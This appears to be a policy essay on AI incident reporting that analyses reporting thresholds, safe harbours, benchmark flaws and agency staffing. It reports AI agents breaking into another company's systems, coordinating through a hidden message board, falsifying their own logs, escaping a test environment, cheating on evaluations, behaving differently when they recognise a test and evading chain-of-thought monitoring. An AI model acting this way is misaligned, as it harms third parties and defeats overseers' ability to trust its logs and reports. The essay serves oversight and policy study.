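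The investigators also found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. A short notification would probably have said that models in a security test had gained access to another company's systems and that OpenAI had contained the problem. An official who read that might have pictured one model exploiting one flaw and asked whether OpenAI had fixed it. With the fuller account, the official could ask harder questions, such as whether OpenAI's monitoring can detect cooperating agents and whether anyone can trust its logs.

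But OpenAI limited the investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. They could therefore explain what the agents did much better than why the company failed to stop them.

OpenAI notified authorities in the European Union of the break-in, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026. If the EU treats the break-in as a serious incident, its Code of Practice calls for regular updates and a final report on the root cause. But the European rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with one another. The public found out about this and similar incidents from researchers, government testers and the companies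 involved.

GovAI makes seven recommendations for closing these gaps:

1. Require developers to report near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to tell which agent took an action.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours, which protect a company from some legal consequences if it reports early and candidly.
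7. Require developers to plan fixes, check that they make them, and spread the lessons across the industry.

### How serious an event must be

A high reporting threshold gives officials less to read, but it hides trends. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident at Hugging Face. His complaint says the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*. OpenAI says it has not identified another incident as severe.

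Suppose that 1 loss of control in 200 does enough harm to require a report. A developer with 80 losses of control in a year would have a 67% chance of sending no reports (0.995⁸⁰ ≈ 0.67). If the number doubled to 160, the chance would still be 45%. An agency that received no reports could hardly tell whether there had been 80 or 160, but it would see the increase at once if the developer had to report every case.

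Near misses are more frequent than disasters, and they can reveal which safeguards work. Suppose two AI agents each try to copy confidential files to an outside server. A monitor blocks one within seconds, and the other fails only because the server is down. Neither does any harm, but the company was lucky in the second case. A near-miss report is therefore most useful if it explains what prevented the harm.

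Deciding what counts as a near miss is difficult. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines near misses as events that could have caused harm but did not, and notes that there was no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Almost any strange action by an agent could have caused harm in some circumstances, so a cautious developer might report 300 near misses and a relaxed one 5. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by naming specific events that a developer can recognise without guessing what might have followed, such as an agent reaching a system it had no permission to use or switching off its own monitoring.

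In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the proposal would require developers to monitor for conduct that could bypass another company's security controls and compromise that company's confidential information. California would presumably have to add a duty to report such conduct. Even then, the rule would be much narrower than GovAI's, as three incidents from 2026 illustrate. Except for the state's verdict on Hugging Face, the entries are inferences from the wording of each rule.

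| Incident | SB 53 today | OpenAI's wording | GovAI's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Not reportable, according to the state | Reportable | Reportable |
| An OpenAI model escapes its test environment and posts on GitHub, a site for sharing code | Probably not | Probably not | Probably reportable |
| An Anthropic model submits incomplete visa applications to the State Department | Probably not | Probably not | Probably reportable |

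California may adopt a broader rule. In September Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations, published in November, include wider incident reporting but need legislation to take effect.

Even a low threshold would miss some dangers if it applied only to frontier developers. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) criticise New York's law for relying on the computing power used in training, because a smaller model can be dangerous when it runs as an agent with access to powerful tools. Developers also can't observe what happens on other people's computers when they release a model for anyone to download. Matias and Zhang want reports from the whole supply chain, including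 the businesses that deploy agents. Agencies would then hear about incidents that no frontier developer could report, but they would be dealing with many more companies, whose records would be less consistent.

### Training, testing and internal use

Exempting some tests makes sense because developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour to find out what their models can do, and reporting every instance would overwhelm the agency with expected results. Kolt and colleagues also warned in 2024 that a duty to disclose safety tests might deter some developers from testing rigorously. The Hugging Face incident suggests a better rule, which would exempt what a model does within the limits of a test but cover anything it does outside them.

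For internal use, California already requires periodic risk summaries from large developers but doesn't specify what they must contain. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, suggest how to fill them. They would cover any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as writing training code or running evaluations, even if the public can use the same model. Their questions concern the models' capabilities, how the company uses them, its safeguards and its internal rules. If a developer can't answer everything, they would give priority to four questions:

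- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how will it respond to them?
- How do the internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public models?
- Which safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

An analyst could use the last answer to notice changes that don't show up in the incident count. If the share falls from 80% to 30% over a year while the number of reported incidents stays the same, the models may have become more reliable, or fewer people may be checking their work. The analyst could then ask which explanation is right.

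These disclosures also carry risks. Competitors could infer from figures on computing power that a new model is coming, and hurry in response. An attacker or a misaligned model could use details of the monitoring to avoid it. Charnock and colleagues would publish a general account and give the details to regulators or trusted assessors. They acknowledge that an agency can't easily check these reports without access to the models. As one remedy, they cite a METR study for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave access to their most capable internal models.

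### When companies report

A short deadline lets an agency respond sooner but makes the report less informative. California's November recommendations would cut the deadline for critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Two days after discovering the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI might have known little more than that it had happened. A 48-hour deadline therefore makes the most sense if companies must also send updates, as they must in Europe.

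Companies can file routine reports on a fixed schedule or only when something changes. With a fixed schedule, an agency can easily notice a missing report. If companies report only changes, an agency that hears nothing can't tell whether nothing changed or the company decided that the change didn't matter. But if reports come every 90 days and changes happen at random times, the agency will learn about a change 45 days late on average, and a new internal model could do a great deal of work in that time.

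Charnock and colleagues would require a report every 90 days or after any significant change, whichever comes sooner. They leave the definition of "significant" to future work, but discuss one proposal to require an update whenever a change invalidates the developer's published safety case. The length of the report would depend on how much the risk had grown, so a quarter with little change might need only a short confirmation. This would save officials time, but the developer would decide whether its own safety case still held. Officials would at least have a chance to disagree when they received the regular report.

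### Format, records and follow-up questions

Standard fields make reports easier to count and compare, while free text lets a company describe something nobody anticipated. A form designed in 2025 would probably not have had a field for hundreds of agents cooperating through a hidden message board. Standard fields also need careful definitions. Suppose a developer makes 1,000 changes to its training process in a month, and its staff review the 600 smallest. It can truthfully report that people review 60% of changes, even if those 600 contain only a tenth of the new code. A useful form would define a few numbers carefully and also require a written account.

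Investigators also depend on the records a company kept. If OpenAI had deleted its logs after 30 days, the evidence of irregular activity in May would have been gone before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Myrow reports that fifteen states have since demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the incident, but this can't recover anything already lost. And since the agents falsified some of their logs, developers should probably keep copies that agents cannot alter. This is expensive, and the logs need protection because they may contain private data and working attack methods.

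Better records would also help a victim identify its attacker. For several days, neither company seems to have known that OpenAI's agents were responsible. If every agent had carried a reliable identifier, Hugging Face might have called OpenAI the same day.

The right to ask follow-up questions may be the easiest of these powers to grant, but SB 53's incident section does not include it. California has instead relied on Attorney General Bonta, who opened an investigation and then sued OpenAI. Bonta says the company failed to provide detailed information on dozens of other incidents, according to *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026). OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed his office several times. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the lawsuit could produce a fuller account through discovery, in which the parties must hand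 over evidence. But a settlement could end discovery early. An official with the right to ask follow-up questions could have requested the same details in August.

Officials with this right might send too many questions or look for unrelated faults, so a law could limit questions to the reported incident and set a deadline for answers. GovAI's independent investigations would be more expensive, which is a reason to reserve them for serious cases. The limits OpenAI placed on METR and Redwood are a good reason for the law to define an investigation's scope.

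### What three proposals would let an analyst infer

Kolt and colleagues proposed a broader reporting scheme in 2024, when President Biden's executive order was still in force. Developers would have told the government about their training runs (including data and methods), test results, incidents, near misses and safeguards. The paper's appendix on biology asks for a list of all biology-related training data. An analyst who saw thousands of virology protocols on that list would be suspicious of a low score on a virology test. Co-author Gillian Hadfield later served on the expert panel behind California's November recommendations, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

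| Proposal | What an analyst could infer | What would remain unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Kolt and colleagues, 2024 | Whether a model's training makes a dangerous ability likely, and whether the developer tested for it | Whether the reports are accurate, unless auditors check them |
| Charnock and colleagues, 2026 | Whether human oversight is shrinking as models do more of the company's work | How often the models cause trouble for each task they do |
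| GovAI, 2026 | Why safeguards failed, and whether the company repaired them | How much activity produced the reported incidents |

The two 2026 proposals would work well together because one covers ordinary operations and the other covers failures. But even with both, an analyst could not tell whether a rise in incidents came from more dangerous agents or from more use. Charnock and colleagues ask what share of the company's internal computing goes to internal models, but not how much work those models do. They considered asking for the number of active internal deployments but gave that lower priority. A regulator that also wants to track incidents should ask how many tasks the company's agents attempted.

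### Reporting to learn and reporting to punish

Reports that help an agency learn can also help it punish the company that wrote them. OpenAI published an account of the Hugging Face incident, let outsiders investigate and told Bonta's office how often it had lost control of its agents. His lawsuit cites that number and seeks civil penalties. If Bonta is right that OpenAI knowingly tested a dangerous product without proper oversight, the penalties may be deserved. But other developers will have noticed that OpenAI disclosed an incident and was then sued.

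A simple calculation shows how strong the temptation to keep quiet can be. Suppose only the developer knows about an incident. Reporting it will cost *R* in lawsuits and lost business. If the developer stays silent, there is a chance *q* that the incident comes out anyway, and then it pays *R* plus a fine *F* for failing to report. A developer that cares only about money will report if

*R* < *q*(*R* + *F*), which means *R* < *qF* / (1 − *q*).

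SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. If the chance of discovery is 5%, a developer will report only if reporting costs it less than about $53,000, and a single lawsuit would cost far more than that. If the chance of discovery is 50%, the limit rises to $1 million. Governments can make reporting more likely by protecting whistleblowers, which raises the chance of discovery (*q*), by increasing the fine (*F*), or by offering a safe harbour, which lowers the cost of reporting (*R*).

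Real companies also value their reputation with officials, and many employees would refuse to hide a dangerous incident. Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because their published frameworks create a written record that officials can later cite against them. But that record deters a company only if it expects the truth to come out.

American aviation faced the same conflict in the 1970s. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood their clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

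The Federal Aviation Administration set up a programme to collect reports of aviation mistakes in 1975, but pilots had reason to distrust an agency that could suspend their licences. A year later NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines or pilots, took over collecting the reports. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others now send confidential reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's analysts can call the sender with questions before removing names and other identifying details. NASA then adds many of the reports to a public database.

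Those who report get limited immunity. The FAA can still use evidence from elsewhere to find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if the violation was inadvertent and the pilot reported it within ten days. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or a lack of competence, and it doesn't apply to a pilot who committed another violation in the previous five years.

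The system has received well over a million reports, so the arrangement has persuaded many people to come forward. But reporting is voluntary, and NASA warns that the number of reports doesn't show how common a problem is. An agency that copied this system for AI might get excellent accounts of near misses without a reliable measure of how often they happen.

The main objection to safe harbours is that they shelter negligence. A company could skimp on safeguards, promptly report each resulting incident and never be penalised. This worry is more serious for AI than for aviation. Pilots have a strong reason to be careful even with immunity, because they are on the plane. A developer's carelessness can endanger people outside the company, and may reflect months of decisions about how much to spend on monitoring.

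The usual reply is that a safe harbour can exclude negligence. A state could protect only unintended events that caused no harm and that the company reported promptly. It could withdraw protection if the company had ignored earlier warnings or failed to fix the fault, and it could leave victims free to sue. Under these terms, OpenAI would probably get no protection for the Hugging Face break-in, because its agents harmed another company and OpenAI had noticed irregular activity two months earlier. It might get protection for many of the other losses of control. The state would give up some penalties in exchange for learning about events it might otherwise never discover.

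Nobody knows whether AI companies would respond to immunity as airline pilots did, so GovAI's suggestion of a trial seems sensible. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) draws on other industries to argue for a mixed system. California could, for instance, require reports of serious incidents but offer immunity only for reports of near misses.

It would also help if one agency learned from the reports and a different one punished developers. California's Office of Emergency Services receives the reports and the attorney general enforces the law, but the office may pass reports to other state agencies, so developers can't rely on that separation. The European AI Office does both jobs. NIST, which does not regulate AI companies, may be the closest American equivalent to NASA, and one of its centres already receives voluntary reports of control incidents.

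### Who may read the reports

California exempts incident reports, whistleblowers' reports and internal-use summaries from its public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must also leave out of its annual summary anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack. These concerns are reasonable because a detailed account of how an agent escaped could help someone repeat the attack.

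Removing a developer's name from a report protects the developer less than removing a pilot's name does in aviation, where there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. If only one company had just tested a new model on a particular benchmark, its competitors would recognise it immediately. Kolt and colleagues suggest giving readers different versions of a report. Other developers would learn about the hazard but not the model's design or training data, and only those that contributed information would receive any. Some government agencies might receive information about dangerous capabilities that others would not.

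Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI already have a private agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). It is unclear how they use the agreement in practice.

Secrecy can also keep useful information from other officials. California restricts internal-use summaries to those with a need to know, and the Government Operations Agency, which will judge auditors' methods, may not qualify. It could then approve an auditor whose tests miss problems that developers have described to the Office of Emergency Services.

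Sharing between countries is even harder. The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have a suitable confidentiality agreement with it. Without such an agreement, EU officials could know more about an incident at a San Francisco company than California officials do.

Perhaps the greatest harm of secrecy is that outside experts can't help. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. Public disclosure can also prompt other companies to check their own systems. Matias and Zhang note that after the Hugging Face incident, developers quickly found similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed. A confidential report to one agency would probably not have had that effect.

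An agency could get some of this help without publishing everything. Kolt and colleagues would let independent experts with good security read the reports on risks and safeguards and advise the government on what to ask for. Under California's November recommendations, licensed assessors would give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials could also publish what went wrong and which safeguard failed, while keeping the method of attack secret. For example, the number of agents that attacked Hugging Face, their secret messages and their falsified logs are useful to a safety researcher but would help an attacker very little.

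## Why frontier models are hard to understand from reports

With good reporting rules, an agency gets the right facts about a model, but those facts may not apply to the next one. After Three Mile Island, the NRC could learn from a valve that had stuck open years earlier because plants of the same design were still running. Frontier developers replace their models several times a year, and the tests change nearly as fast. Some of the resulting obstacles only slow an agency's learning, while others prevent routine reports from answering certain questions.

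### Tests that models outgrow

A test can measure a model's limits only if some of its tasks are too hard for that model. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon chart, with a notice in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. METR had enlarged the test about three months earlier, but only 31 of the 228 tasks in the enlarged test lasted eight hours or more, up from 14 before (METR, 2026).

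The hours are also uncertain, because METR has to estimate how long each task takes a human. In March METR (2026) suggested that correcting for errors in these estimates might shorten the best models' horizons by about 30%, and it couldn't rule out a reduction of up to 60%. A reported horizon of 10 hours could therefore be 4. METR (2026) explains in a note on the method's limits that comparisons between models are a little firmer, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. An official can therefore trust the number of hours less than a finding that a model has a much longer horizon than its predecessor.

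Other tests contain mistakes. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects that developers had used widely since 2024 to show progress. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that software engineers reviewed 138 problems that an older OpenAI model often failed, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some problems had checks that accepted only one way of writing the solution, and others had checks for features that the problem never mentioned. OpenAI also found that every frontier model it checked had seen some of the problems or solutions in training. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also rates the test "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

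Those 82 problems make up 16.4% of the test, so a model that solved all the others but none of these would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. A model with that score could improve much further only by guessing the hidden requirements or remembering them from training, so an agency that used the score to track programming ability would increasingly have been tracking memory.

OpenAI recommended a replacement called SWE-bench Pro, then retracted the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the test's tasks are broken. The best score on its public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks were sound, at least 10 of those 80 points came from broken tasks. Some broken tasks had checks so lax that an incomplete solution could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent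 of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

When developers abandon a test, an agency loses the series of results it was learning from, but it can often link the old results to the new ones if some models are scored on both tests. Statisticians do the same when they change the basket of goods in a price index, by pricing both baskets for a while. Suppose three models score 60%, 70% and 80% on an old test and 20%, 35% and 50% on its replacement. An analyst can then see that a later score of 65% on the new test continues the trend. Without these overlapping results, the agency would have to start a new baseline.

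### How the set-up changes the score

ARC Prize, a nonprofit, runs ARC-AGI-3, a test in which models play unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. In September it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model can see and remember. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and leaves the model to record any information it will need later. The other keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the other, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

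OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

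A reader can't correct for the harness with a fixed multiplier. The change in harness nearly tripled Sol's score but raised Astra's best score by only about 60%. When ARC Prize set Astra to use little reasoning, the same change raised its score more than fivefold, from 17.5% to 98.0%.

Journalists who cover AI have misread these results. After the launch, many outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. The technology site TNW later admitted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had made this comparison too. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement on Sol's 7.8%.

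The score from the standard harness is better for comparing companies, but an official judging what a criminal could do with the product should start with the higher score, because paying customers can use the settings that produced it. A reporting form could ask for both scores and a description of each set-up, which would remove most of the confusion with little extra work. A low score can never prove that a model lacks an ability, because someone may later find a better set-up.

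### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, reported that special training had cut the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4% in their tests. But the training also made models more aware of their situation. Covert actions became more common when the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about being in a test, and rarer when they added such reasoning. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) points out that part of the improvement may have come from models recognising the test.

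Newer models are better at telling tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models records of both and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session. Guessing would give 50%, and the models scored between 76% and 89%. In the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model tested scored highest. These measurements depend on the question asked, since a question that works well on one model can do little better than chance on another.

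A model that recognises it is being tested may or may not act on that knowledge. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post (cheema, 2026), Anthropic found that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no indication of whether those choices made the model look safer than it is, or by how much.

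Models that suspect they are being tested can behave better or worse as a result. OpenAI compared how six of its models behaved in a test of respecting warnings and in roughly similar cases from real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). What the models thought the test was for seems to have mattered most. They succeeded in 61% of the attempts in which they guessed its purpose correctly, but in only 23% of those in which they thought it was checking whether they would resist malicious instructions. In *SayDo* (2026), a study of models controlling simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others, though the study found that suspecting a test had no systematic influence on outcomes.

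An official can't easily correct for such a gap between test results and real use. Suppose a seventh OpenAI model respects warnings in 50% of test runs. If its gap is in the same range as those of the other six, it would respect warnings between 60% and 87% of the time in real use. If the official doesn't know the direction of the gap, they can infer very little about the real rate from the test result.

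Vishwarupe and colleagues work out which conclusions still hold if a model can recognise that it is being tested. If a model does something dangerous in a test, it is capable of doing it, whether or not it recognised the test. A claim about how often the model misbehaves is weaker, and a claim that the rate is below some limit may be wrong. In their example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs and the limit is 10%. If being in a test lowers its scheming rate by 20 percentage points, the rate outside tests is 25%. Repeating the test wouldn't reveal this, because every run would have the same bias.

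Routine test results alone therefore can't show how often a model misbehaves in real use. A developer can make the comparison that OpenAI made, but an agency has no access to customers' sessions and would have to ask the developer for the comparison.

### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Developers monitor many models by reading the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra had more control over what it wrote and was less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI based this finding largely on tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It also found that Astra behaved better than Sol overall.

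Part of the evidence for that better behaviour was a simulation using more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. But the number of flags, like the number of incidents, also depends on how much misbehaviour the monitor catches. If, hypothetically, the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour and only 40% of Astra's, the two models would have misbehaved about equally often. A monitor can also see a model's actions, but an official who doesn't know the catch rate for each model can't rule out that the monitor missed more of Astra's misbehaviour.

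A developer could estimate what share of misbehaviour its monitor catches by planting known examples in its records and counting how many the monitor finds. It would have to repeat this for each new model. Without such checks, an agency could conclude that models are becoming safer when the monitor is actually missing more of their misbehaviour.

This problem may well grow. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra's design, a "looped Transformer", alarmed several safety experts, who feared that other companies would copy and extend it until nobody could follow their models' reasoning. In November OpenAI reported that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, evaded this kind of monitoring better than Astra in some tests, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi's review of the company's safety document.

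### The pace of replacement

Epoch AI's capabilities index combines results from many tests. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the lead on the index changed 17 times, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Under California's default schedule, developers summarize the risks from internal use of their models every three months, or about thirteen weeks, so by the time an official reads about the leading model, another has probably overtaken it.

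A model is still relevant after a competitor overtakes it, since people may keep using it for months. But companies also replace their own models quickly, and outside testers struggle to keep up. METR needs at least one or two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, and in May it had not published a figure for GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 or Claude Opus 4.7.

Developers replace frontier models so quickly that there is little data on each one. Suppose a developer has two reportable incidents a month and replaces its main model every two months, so each model has about four incidents. If the next model had eight, that would be weak evidence that it was less safe, because if the two were equally safe, the newer one would still have eight or more of the twelve incidents about 19% of the time by chance. By the time the agency had enough reports to be sure, the developer would have replaced the model. Reporting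 smaller events would help a lot. If one model had 40 incidents and the next had 80, there would be almost no doubt that the newer one was less safe.

Caputo (2025) explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that developers used to improve their models mainly by training them on more data with more computing power. Regulators could therefore use those two inputs to roughly predict what a new model could do before any reports arrived. Caputo warned that this would become harder as companies turned to other methods, such as giving models more time to reason.

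### Few developers and rare disasters

With only a handful of frontier developers, an agency can't easily use statistics to work out which safety practices prevent incidents. Suppose an official ranks five developers by the share of their training code that humans review, highest first, and then by their incidents per task, lowest first. Five developers can be ranked in 120 ways, so the two rankings would match exactly by luck 0.8% of the time. If one neighbouring pair is swapped, the evidence is weaker, because luck would produce a match at least that close about 4% of the time. If the official checked ten unrelated practices this way, there would be about a one-in-three chance that at least one matched at least that closely by luck.

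More reports wouldn't solve this, because they would come from the same five companies. The official would learn more by studying in detail why a particular safeguard failed.

A clean record is also weak evidence that the risk of catastrophe is low. If five developers each had an 18% risk of catastrophe every year, all five would still get through three years without one about 5% of the time (0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05, for 15 company-years). Almost nobody would accept an annual risk anywhere near 18%.

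Because reactor disasters are rare, the NRC calculated how close each near miss had come to damaging a reactor's core. That calculation needs failure rates for the remaining safeguards, which engineers could estimate from long experience with pumps and valves. Nobody has comparable records for AI monitors. A capable model might also get around several safeguards by the same method, so multiplying their individual failure rates could make a disaster look far less likely than it is. AI regulators can use near misses to learn which safeguards are weak, but they can't yet use them to calculate a credible probability of catastrophe.

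### Measures that only the developer can compute

Some of the most important results depend on data that developers keep private. One is how much AI speeds up a developer's own research, which matters because a large acceleration could produce dangerous abilities before anyone was ready. Anthropic concluded in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that its internal measures "do not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration". An outsider would need detailed records of Anthropic's work to recalculate the acceleration.

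In November METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. Within days, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not cross its threshold for this danger. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, argued that confidence in that decision was not justified given METR's figures. The estimate concerned a newer internal model, which partly defends Anthropic's decision, although thezvi considers the two models reasonably close in ability. An official who read only the decision would not have known how close the company might be to a factor of 2. Agencies should therefore ask for the estimate and its range as well as the decision, and for an outside check when the range includes the threshold.

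Companies can also choose flattering comparisons. According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google's 217-page safety report for the model compares it with one predecessor on some measures and a different predecessor on others, so that Argon always comes out ahead. An agency could prevent this by naming the comparison model in advance.

### Do past reports go out of date?

If each model differs from the last, an agency could spend years becoming expert in models that nobody uses any more. This is a serious objection to relying on routine reports, and OpenAI's recent models support it. In June, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks more often than any public model METR had tested. By December, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had cheated the least in a comparison by Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI systems. It exploited gaps in the scoring in 0.8% of cases across 25 scenarios, according to UA.News' *OpenAI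 and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. The two sets of tests differ, and a model that recognises a test may cheat less in it. But an official who had concluded in June that OpenAI's models were unusually prone to cheating would probably have misjudged the company's next models.

Supporters of routine reporting can reply that an agency also learns about the company, whose testing methods, candour and forecasting errors may stay much the same from one model to the next. Gray Swan's results give this some support, since OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places. But the results also show that a company can be good at one kind of safety and bad at another. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of cases, while two of its Gemini 4 models were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they were given.

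OpenAI's trouble with coding tests is a fairer way to test the reply, because it concerns the company's judgment rather than a model's behaviour. An official who had kept notes on the February announcement would have recorded that tests built from old software projects often reject correct answers, and that models may have seen the solutions in training. The notes would also have shown that OpenAI had three experts review every problem in 2024 and still missed many flaws. The official would have credited the company with publishing a finding that undermined its own past scores.

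OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in the same announcement. The tasks in that test also came from the histories of software projects, so the notes would have given the official good reason to ask for an audit before relying on it. OpenAI's own audit in July would have proved the official right. By then OpenAI had replaced GPT-5.2, the model it had discussed most in February, but the notes were just as useful. They would not, however, have helped the official predict that scores on SWE-bench Pro would rise to 80%. The reply therefore seems right about how far to trust a company's claims, but not about what its next model will be able to do.

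Officials can narrow that gap a little by looking at a developer's past forecasting errors. Suppose a developer predicted its models' scores on a dangerous task before each of its last five launches, and every model beat the prediction by 10 to 20 points. If it now predicts that a new model will score 5 points below the level that requires stronger safeguards, officials should expect the model to exceed that level. The agency can make this correction only if developers record their predictions before they run the tests. It also has to keep comparing predictions with results, because a company can change its methods or become less candid under pressure.

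### Which reports remain informative

An agency with little time should give priority to the reports near the top of this table. The periods are rough judgments, not measurements.

| Kind of report | How long it is likely to stay useful | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Account of an incident and why safeguards failed | Years | The same weakness can affect later models |
| Description of monitoring and human review, with catch rates | Until the company changes its models or methods | It helps officials interpret every incident count |
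| Finding that a model can do something dangerous | As long as people can use the model, and as a warning about its successors | Recognising the test doesn't undo a demonstrated ability |
| Comparison of two models in the same set-up | Until models outgrow the test | Some errors affect both models equally |
| Single score on a standard test | Months | The test, the set-up and the model all change |
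| Good behaviour in a test | Doubtful from the start, unless the developer compares it with real use | The model may have recognised the test |
| Company's verdict without the underlying figures | Doubtful from the start | Nobody outside can check it |

Accounts of incidents are also useful because testers can turn them into new tests. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but it may have recognised the test. An official should ask OpenAI how often Astra mentioned being tested during those runs, and whether the company's monitors have caught Astra exceeding its authority in real work.

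## Staff, money and independence

The agency needs staff to put such questions to OpenAI and judge the answers, and California has budgeted for very few. The governor's proposed budget for 2026–27 included two positions and $618,000 for SB 53 at the Office of Emergency Services, and eight positions and $2.2 million at the Department of Justice, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The California Assembly Budget Committee's *Floor Report of the 2026-27 Budget* (2026), which sets out the agreement reached by late June, lists the same positions and amounts.

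### What agencies have now

According to both documents, the money for the two emergency-office positions is for setting up one channel for incident reports and another for confidential summaries of internal-use risk. Neither mentions analysing what arrives. The governor's budget gave the office 1,914 positions in total, so the two for SB 53 are about one in a thousand. The office will spend $668,000, slightly more than its SB 53 funding, on helping cities and counties plan for pets in evacuations.

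Part of the explanation is that legislators amended SB 53 late. The administration told the Senate committee that, as a result, the bill's cost analysis left out the Office of Emergency Services. The analysis did include the Justice Department's costs, and the department's budget roughly matched them.

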